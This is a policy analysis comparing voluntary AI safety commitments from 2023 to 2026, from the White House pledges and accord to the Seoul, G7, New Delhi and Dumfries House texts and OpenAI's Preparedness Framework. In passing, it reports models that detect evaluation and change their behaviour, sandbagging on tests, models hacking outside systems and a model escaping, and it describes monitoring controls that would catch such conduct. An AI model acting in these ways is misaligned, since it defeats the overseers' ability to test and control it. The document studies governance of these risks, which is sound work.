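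Detection is also harder with AI. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promise only because the law required every sizeable factory to report its emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Researchers have scored AI companies on their pledges, but they have no comparable public record of how dangerous each model is. Inspections every 17 months would also miss whole generations of models. Rost notes that recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

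## What have developers promised the White House?

AI developers have made two sets of promises to the White House, one under President Biden in 2023 and one under President Trump in 2026. The 2023 commitments cover a wide range of subjects, from testing for weapons risks to labelling AI-made pictures. The 2026 accord covers fewer subjects and is mostly about how a company supervises itself, but since December it has had deadlines, which the 2023 commitments never had.

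### The eight commitments of July 2023

In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss their responsibility for safety. On 21 July, those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced eight commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text.

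The longest commitment covers red-teaming. Each company promised to develop a detailed testing regime for its major public releases, partly with independent experts. Testers would check whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, can find and exploit software flaws, can copy itself, or is biased, and what it can do when connected to other systems. For example, a developer might pay a virologist to spend two weeks trying to get the model's help with a dangerous pathogen. But the commitment sets no pass mark, so if the model did help, the company could release it anyway without breaking its promise to test.

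The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. For example, if someone found a phrase that switched off one chatbot's refusals, its developer could warn the others before the trick spread. Most concretely, the companies promised to set up or join a forum for agreeing on safety standards. Within a week, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic announced one, the Frontier Model Forum.

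Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs, storing the weights securely and watching for insider threats, such as an employee copying files for a rival. The commitment covers only weights that a company wants to keep secret. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days earlier, and the commitment did not bar it from publishing more.

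Companies also promised to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, through contests, prizes or a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay people who find faults). A company that already had a bounty programme for its ordinary software could extend it to AI.

The commitment on labelling has the most exceptions. Companies promised to develop watermarks (signals hidden in a file) or provenance data (a record of where the file came from). They also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made a picture, video or recording. The commitment leaves out text, so a chatbot could still write a fake review without marking it. It also exempts the default voices of AI assistants and anything people can easily tell isn't real. Most importantly, it applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its labelling system, and with no deadline for developing one, a company could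 put off labelling indefinitely.

The companies promised to publish a report for each significant new release, covering what the model can do, where it fails and which uses suit it. The report should include the safety tests, the results of adversarial testing and the model's effects on fairness and bias. A company can leave out test details that would be irresponsible to publish. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than most because they can see whether a report was published, but they can't easily tell whether the company left out an embarrassing result.

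The remaining commitments are to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. They are so loosely worded that a developer with one small project on each could plausibly claim to comply.

### Which models the 2023 promises cover

Any promise about specific models covers only generative AI that is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The scope clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for image generation. This limit affects five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, protection of weights, rewards for reporting faults, labelling and public reports.

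These five promises therefore applied to the next generation of models, not to the chatbots people were using in July 2023. OpenAI didn't have to publish a new report on GPT-4, for example, or offer a bounty for finding its faults.

The clause is less clear about later models, because "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a model comes out. If it refers to July 2023, the clause covers almost every serious new model in 2026, including many cheap ones. If it refers to the release date, a company has to test and report on a model only if it is more powerful than everything already on the market. A developer that released an excellent model a week after a rival released a slightly better one would not have to do either. The list of named models supports the July 2023 reading, which is also more useful. Under either reading, it is unclear how to judge whether a model is "overall" more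 powerful when it is better at chemistry but worse at programming.

The administration changed the clause for the eight companies that signed in September 2023, which the White House announcement lists as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Each company's promises cover models more powerful than the most advanced one it had produced. The change was sensible because few of these companies were competing to build a successor to GPT-4. Under the July wording, a company well behind OpenAI could have signed all eight commitments without ever having a model to which those five applied.

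But one version can cover a model that the other does not. Suppose Cohere had released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 but stronger than anything it had made before. Cohere's promises would have covered that model, but OpenAI's would not have covered the same model if OpenAI had released it.

The September announcement also summarises the promise on weights a little differently. The companies agreed that it was vital to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company such as Stability, which was known for publishing its image models, could keep publishing them but would have to consider security first.

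### How long the 2023 promises last

Apple signed separately in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. Under the White House text, the companies "intend" to keep their promises until there are regulations on "substantially the same issues", with no fixed end date.

The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. The EU's duties for general-purpose models now overlap with the promises on testing and security, and California's law overlaps with the promise on public reports. A company could argue that these laws have replaced parts of its pledge. That argument would be weak in the United States, since Congress has passed no equivalent law, and weaker still for promises that the other laws don't cover. The companies also only "intend" to continue, so a company could stop and say that its intentions had changed.

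Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but that didn't end the commitments, because they were never part of the order. Nothing in the 2026 accord cancels them either. On the most natural reading, the five companies that signed both texts (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) still have both sets of promises to keep.

### One accord with two names

News reports use two names for the promises of 29 September 2026. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as do Mascellino and Basu.

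The "Joint Commitment" and the "Accord" are almost certainly the same document. Both have the same date, the same six signatories and the same four layers of controls. Trump published the text on Truth Social, his social media platform. "Joint Commitment" seems to be the title on the page, and the administration calls the agreement the "Accord".

### The four layers of control

The accord is based on the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of "controls and audits".

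The first layer is the controls themselves. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which has companies monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment. Alignment here means roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor. Companies must also make sure their models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. For instance, a developer might record every command an AI agent gives during a test and automatically stop the test if the agent tries to reach an outside network.

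An internal team then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. It might find that the recording covered finished models but not those still in training, or that staff had ignored 40 alerts over a weekend. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both groups that check them.

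Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, with staff who manage the risks, others who check them, outside auditors and a board committee. But a bank also has a government supervisor who can demand to see the reports and order changes, and the accord gives nobody that role.

The board committee may be the most valuable of the four layers, because it gives safety staff a way around executives who won't listen. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that reported only to those executives might have done little good, but a committee of directors could at least have asked why nobody had acted.

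The committee's independence depends on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could in practice replace directors who objected too strongly to a release. The accord also doesn't require that the committee be able to stop a release.

The accord does not set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model or stop training it. The heads of several signatories had said that month that AI was advancing too fast, but they did not promise in the accord to slow down. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models become more capable, so they could add a danger limit later.

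### Who signed in 2026, and who didn't

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was giving a keynote at the company's developer conference that day. xAI is part of SpaceX, so in December the White House listed SpaceX as the signatory.

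Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both were among the first seven companies to make commitments in 2023. They are the most important American companies missing, because both develop their own models and run data centres that other developers depend on. Microsoft is still under some federal oversight through its May 2026 testing agreement with the Commerce Department, but Amazon was not part of that agreement.

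Of the 16 companies that made the Biden-era commitments, 11 have not signed the accord. The absence of some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, hardly matters, because an agreement about frontier models has little to do with them. xAI is the only signatory that had not made the earlier commitments.

All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, or Mistral, the main French developer. Critics could therefore object that careful companies will lose business to less careful ones, although internal checks and an audit probably cost a large developer very little compared with training a model.

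### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. The administration assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

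On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the first steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House statement. The table below adds what each step leaves open.

| Date | What the companies agreed | What has no date or definition |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
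| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit starts or ends, and who is qualified to do it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company sees the result |

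The biggest gap is the lack of a date for finishing an audit. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, even if the work didn't begin until the summer. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also points out that the statement doesn't define the "critical areas" the controls must monitor. The accord's examples of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are the obvious place to start. Faisal says the roadmaps are meant to deal with the cybersecurity and biosecurity risks.

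The order of the steps is also a little awkward. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, but companies don't need minimum standards for those controls until a month after they hire the auditor. The board committee could meet on the day the standards are due, before the auditor has had time to test anything. Its first review would probably be about whether the company had hired the right people and written the right documents.

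This may be unavoidable. The companies had 28 days to meet the December deadlines, and a serious audit of how a developer monitors its models could take months. A later date for the audit would have been reasonable, though, and the task force could still set one.

The December wording may also expand the auditor's job. The accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, while the White House statement, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, this means examining the models as well as the procedures. The auditor would then need to test unreleased models, which requires far more access than reviewing documents. The auditors' actual role will depend on the contracts that companies sign by the end of the year.

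Each company is also responsible for its own "internal" standards, so there could be six different minimums. The companies' regular meetings and the Frontier Model Forum might make these standards more alike. Faisal reports that the Forum will now handle communication between the task force and the signatories.

### How the two texts compare

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
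| Subjects | Red-teaming, information sharing, protection of weights, rewards for reporting faults, labelling, public reports, research on societal risks, AI for social problems | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, external assessment, a board committee |
| Models covered | Generative models beyond the industry frontier, or beyond the company's own best model for September signatories | "Frontier models", without a definition |
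| Stage covered | Mostly public release | Training and deployment |
| Precision | Fairly detailed descriptions, no deadlines | Brief descriptions, with deadlines for first steps added in December |
| Who checks | Outside experts help to test models; nobody has the job of checking compliance | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| What the public gets | Reports on significant new models, including test results | A roadmap for controls; no promise to publish audits |
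| Role of later law | Expected to replace the promises | A possibility |
| Companies | 16, in three rounds | 6 |

The accord is better suited to dangers that appear before a model goes on sale. Suppose a model still in testing breaks into another company's computers. The 2023 promise on red-teaming applies to major public releases, so the developer could say that the promise didn't yet require a full set of tests. Under the accord, the controls should detect the break-in, and the board committee should hear about it. If the controls fail, the internal team should find out why.

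On the other hand, the public would learn much more under the 2023 commitments. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model helps with chemical weapons could look for the answer in the report that its developer promised to publish. The accord is supposed to give the public "confidence" in the technology, but it doesn't require a company to publish anything its auditor finds. Outsiders would have to trust that the company had received a report and that the report was good.

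The accord also omits bias, privacy, the labelling of AI-made content and the protection of model weights from theft, all of which the earlier text covers. The omission of weight protection is surprising in an agreement about frontier models, because none of the accord's controls would apply to a stolen copy. The 2023 promise on weights still applies to five of the signatories, but xAI never made that promise.

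### How supporters and critics read the accord

Supporters of the accord back it for different reasons. Huang presented it as proof that safety and innovation are compatible, and said that the developers were "moving together as one". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the accord is only a start and "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei said much the same. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

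Londono (2026) takes a position between these in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The critics' main complaint is that companies face no penalty for breaking their word. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and calls the accord a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further, telling NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was through strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. In his view, the accord leaves companies with the same reasons to rush, while the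 public suffers the consequences of their mistakes.

Pascal is right that the accord doesn't change what a company gains by releasing a model early, but the claim that only law can reduce the risks goes too far. An internal team that catches an escaping model has reduced a risk even if no law required the company to create that team. The accord could do some good in companies whose leaders already want to be careful and need a reason to give safety staff more authority, but it offers much less protection against leaders who don't want to be careful.

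Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. That worry is reasonable for regulators who lack expertise, but it applies equally to the external auditors in the accord he had just signed. If a private auditor can learn enough to assess a developer's controls, a government inspector with the same access and training presumably could too.

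The two administrations also disagree about what should come next. In 2023, the White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement. According to webindia123, the 2026 text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the text, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the House's earlier AI proposals as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

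## What have developers promised in international forums?

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set a level of danger at which they would withhold a model. The White House accord sets no such level, but all six of its signatories had already made this promise. The other main international texts are a G7 code of conduct from 2023, the pledges from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. They cover a wider range of subjects, but none is as demanding as the Seoul commitments.

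### The Seoul commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight numbered points under three outcomes. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. A company must assess a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close its models are to those thresholds. It must explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds and decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

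Suppose a developer has decided that a model would pose an intolerable risk if it could guide someone with basic training in biology through making a known pathogen. Tests show that its new model can do this. The developer trains the model to refuse and adds a filter, but testers keep getting past both. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer can't release the model or continue developing it unless it finds a safeguard that works. The White House commitments of 2023, which set no threshold for acceptable risk, would have allowed the release.

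The weakness is that the company chooses the threshold and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It could set the threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The text partly guards against this. Companies should get advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and should explain their choices with specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But most of these conditions are worded with "should" rather than the "will" used in the main promises.

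The second outcome is accountability, which here means that a company makes particular people responsible for keeping the promises and gives them enough resources to do it. The third is transparency. A company must publish how it is carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It should share the more sensitive details privately with its government or another trusted body.

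Companies must also explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing their models and frameworks. A company could therefore comply by stating that no outsiders take part. The White House accord is stricter on this point because it calls for an external auditor.

The most concrete duty was to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A company can later change or even weaken its framework, but it has to announce the change and give its reasons.

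The companies also affirmed a list of "best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item. This added little for American companies such as Google, which had already made those commitments. xAI had not, so its promise in Seoul to protect its unreleased model weights was new.

### Who signed at Seoul, and which models count

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The UK government called the agreement a world first because it covered companies from so many regions.

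Four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). They signed in the week before the French summit, so they had only days to publish a framework on time.

The 20 companies that signed include three from China, which is an advantage over the White House accord, which has none. A limit on dangerous models is easier for an American company to accept if some of its Chinese competitors have accepted it too. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, stronger competitors than those three, did not sign.

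The commitments also cover only "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. On a strict reading, they do not apply to any model from a company slightly behind the leaders, so some signatories, such as IBM and Samsung, may never have had a model that was covered. Like the scope clause of 2023, the definition does not specify whether the most advanced models are those of May 2024 or those on the market when a new model comes out.

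### How a frontier safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because the company has since had to apply the framework's strictest rule. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that shut down one hospital would be well below that level, although OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms.

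A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks that use them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. A model that needs an expert to point it to the right part of the program would not meet the first test, though it might well reach the High threshold.

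OpenAI tests for these abilities during development and again before release. It uses automated tests that it can repeat for every new version, and slower, deeper investigations to check that the automated tests are reliable. For example, a tester might give a model an attacker's usual tools and a copy of a well-defended company network, then record whether it breaks in without hints. A model may also sandbag, which means it does worse on a test than it would in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must use a method that overcomes it or assume that the model is about as capable as it could plausibly be.

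OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The required safeguards depend on which threshold a model reaches. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs strong protection against theft. It also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

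In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what the Critical safeguards should be. Its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is close to what the companies promised at Seoul, except that OpenAI writes the standard that allows it to resume.

The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI found that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The finding followed a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also started to rewrite the framework and introduced monitoring that increased its computing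 needs by about 20%.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold, making it the first model the company had rated Critical, and described stronger safeguards for its release. In practice, the Critical rating led to a limited pause and more protection, and OpenAI was rewriting its rules while deciding how to apply them to a model it already had. The framework did at least force OpenAI to make that decision openly. Without a published threshold, outsiders would have had no reason to expect a pause.

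Another provision makes the framework less dependable. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. One argument for this is that holding back a model does less good once an equally dangerous one is available. Another is that threatening to drop a promise if a rival drops one may discourage the rival from going first. But the provision also covers rivals that have promised nothing. DeepSeek could release such a model without breaking any Seoul commitment, and OpenAI could then cite the release as a reason to relax its own rules.

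### The G7's eleven actions

The G7 published its Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023, seven months before the Seoul summit. The code is open to any organisation that develops advanced AI, and it has eleven actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including through internal and outside testing.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
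3. Publish what each system can do, where it fails, and which uses suit it.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and publish policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Use watermarks or similar methods, where feasible, to help people recognise AI-made content.
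8. Give priority to research on reducing societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Control the data that goes into models, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most of the list also appears in the White House commitments of three months earlier. The main additions are published risk policies and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. A novelist whose books a developer used without permission could find some support in the last action, but none in the White House or Seoul texts.

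The code has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds. Its introduction rules out systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but developers don't have to define a substantial risk in advance. For instance, a company could find that its model helps users make nerve agents, add a filter that works most of the time, and plausibly claim to have followed the first action. Under the Seoul commitments, it would at least have to compare the remaining risk with a limit it had already published.

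### The OECD questionnaire

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code has a regular reporting scheme. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the G7 asked the organisation to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD launched the scheme in February 2025.

Companies fill in a standard questionnaire. The first version covered seven areas, which CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. The current version, 2.0, still follows the code's eleven actions but is also open to organisations that only use AI or supply it to others.

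The OECD received 25 reports in the first round and another 35 in 2026, including ten from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school have each reported twice. The Paris transport operator RATP has also reported, but no Chinese organisation has.

This mix of organizations makes the scheme less useful for judging frontier developers. A school can answer questions about how it manages AI, but its answers have little in common with those of a company testing whether a model can hack into a power grid.

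Under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. If a developer wrote that outside experts had tested its model for three weeks and linked to a blog post about it, staff would check that the link worked, but not whether the testing had taken place.

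The scheme's one sanction is removal from an OECD page that shows the names and logos of organisations that have committed to the code and completed the questionnaire. The OECD can remove an organisation that gives false information, acts inconsistently with its report or goes more than a year without reporting. Since the OECD doesn't investigate, a journalist or former employee would normally have to discover a false answer first. The reporting deadline is easier to check. For example, at the end of November 2026, Amazon's only listed report was from October 2025.

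The reports still have some value because every organisation has to answer all the questions and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. An outsider can compare what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote on the same subject, and can see if a company's answer becomes vaguer from one year to the next. Such comparisons take much more work under the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own format. The best arrangement would probably combine the two in a standard yearly form on which each developer stated its thresholds and how close its latest model had come to them.

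### The New Delhi pledges

The February 2026 summit in India was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the summits' focus from "AI safety" towards spreading the technology and using it for development.

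On 19 February, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments and outlined two of them. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 of the companies involved. Seven are large foreign developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

The first pledge concerns data on how people use AI. Vaishnaw described it as "advancing real-world AI usage through anonymised and aggregated insights", according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The Asia Group says the aim is to better measure how AI is used in the economy. A developer might, for example, publish the share of Indian users who ask its chatbot for help with programming, farming or schoolwork, without revealing what any one person typed. Governments need such figures to work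 out which jobs AI is changing, and usually only the developers have them.

The second pledge is to test models in more languages and for more real-world uses, as Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reports. A health chatbot that gives sound advice in English may make serious mistakes in Marathi, and a company that tests it only in English won't find them. Testing in more languages also matters for safety, because a model's refusals can be less reliable in languages that are rare in its training data. None of the earlier texts deals with this directly.

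Neither pledge addresses weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Vaishnaw's outline also didn't specify a number of languages or a date. A company that tested its model in Hindi and published one page of statistics could say it had done what it promised.

All seven foreign companies, including Cohere, signed at Seoul in the first round, and the two new pledges do not cancel those earlier promises. The later summit might have been used to make the Seoul promises stricter, but the companies made new ones on other subjects instead.

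### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, drafted the newest text. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The foundation then developed the wording in confidential talks with participants and published ten principles on 4 December. The Times nicknamed them the "Machina Carta".

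*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles. Some concern control and design: caution at the frontier is common sense, power over AI should not go unaccountable, humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. The others describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment, with fairly shared benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work and wider access to education.

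Most companies could agree to all of these principles without changing anything. The "practical implications" beneath each principle are more useful. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, one is that anyone facing a very serious decision that AI helped to make, such as one about their medical care, schooling or a court case, should have a way to appeal to a person. Another is that children and vulnerable adults need special protection from manipulation. A third is that companies that build data centres without involving local people may find the projects politically unsustainable.

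Unlike most of the voluntary texts, this one covers risky uses of AI as well as risky models, because it includes a right to appeal similar to the right to human review in Brazil's bill. But a patient wrongly refused treatment by an AI system would normally need to appeal to the hospital, and the companies involved in the principles mostly develop the models. OpenAI can't promise that a hospital will have someone to hear the appeal, although it could require this of hospitals that use its models.

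It isn't clear that anyone has signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), is safer to rely on. It mentions only "participants" from those companies and from Amazon, and has no list of signatories. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, said the company welcomed the principles, which is weaker than agreeing to follow them.

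The foundation also states that it is not trying to prescribe a system of regulation, and no organisation is responsible for checking whether companies follow the principles. Thesis9 argues that campaigners and journalists can still quote the principles against a company that ignores them. This would work reasonably well against a company that removed any route to a human appeal, because outsiders could see that, but badly for "prudence at the frontier", because people could disagree about whether a release was prudent.

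Hassabis said at the launch that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). None of the ten headings contains a promise by each company to spend a stated share of its computing budget on that research, though such a promise would have been easy to check. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed why companies could no longer act as if the decisions were theirs alone.

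### The four texts compared

| Text | Who asked | Who signed | Most specific promise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 | No fixed list; organisations commit to it when they join the OECD scheme | Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Yearly public reports; the OECD checks that they are complete, not that they are true |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 16 companies, then 20 | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its own thresholds | Frameworks due by February 2025; no official checker |
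| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Indian government | At least 11 companies | Provide anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI | None in the minister's outline |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation as drafter | No published list; at least six large companies took part | A human appeal in the most consequential decisions | None |

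## How do governments consult other countries before announcing commitments?

AI companies sell the same models almost everywhere, so a promise to one government affects people and regulators in many other countries. No rule requires governments to consult those countries first. In 2023, the Biden administration named twenty countries it had consulted on the White House commitments. The G7 members negotiated their code of conduct together, and Britain and South Korea took a text to companies in several countries. The Trump administration appears not to have consulted any foreign government before the September 2026 accord.

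### The twenty countries of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the first seven companies' pledges, lists the 20 countries that the US government consulted. Seven are in Asia and the Pacific: Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. Five are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) and four are in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile). The other four are Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and Nigeria.

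The list includes all six of the United States' G7 partners. It also extends well beyond rich allies to countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which had no company close to building a frontier model but had many citizens who would use one.

China is not on the list, although it had more advanced AI companies than almost any country that is. Its absence fits the administration's stated plan to work with "allies and partners". The EU as an institution is not on the list either, although four of its member states are. Its absence is harder to explain, because seven weeks earlier the US government and the European Commission had promised to write a voluntary code together. The White House may have counted those talks separately. Still, the EU was negotiating the AI Act at the time, so its officials probably had more reason than most to comment on the commitments.

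### What the White House meant by "consulted"

In July, the administration wrote that it had "already consulted on the voluntary commitments" with the twenty countries. In the fact sheet for the eight companies that joined in September, the White House listed the same twenty countries but wrote that the administration had consulted them "in developing these commitments".

The July wording would be accurate even if an American diplomat had only shown each government the finished text the day before the announcement. The September wording implies that the governments could comment before the text was final.

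There is little sign that foreign governments changed anything between the July and September announcements. Both fact sheets summarise the same eight promises in nearly the same words. In September, the administration says labelling AI-made content helps "creativity and productivity" rather than only creativity, and it no longer calls the dangers of bias insidious. The more important change was to which models the promises cover. That change suited companies far behind OpenAI, and it isn't something Chile or Singapore would obviously have requested. A foreign government could have won a change before July, but the published text wouldn't show it.

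Neither fact sheet gives the dates of the consultations, the officials involved, the documents they saw or anything they asked for. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the White House had consulted "a number of countries", but gave no further detail. No official from any of the twenty governments seems to have published an account. The administration probably talked to all of them, since it named them publicly and any could have objected, but the claim that they helped to develop the commitments is based on one phrase in a press document.

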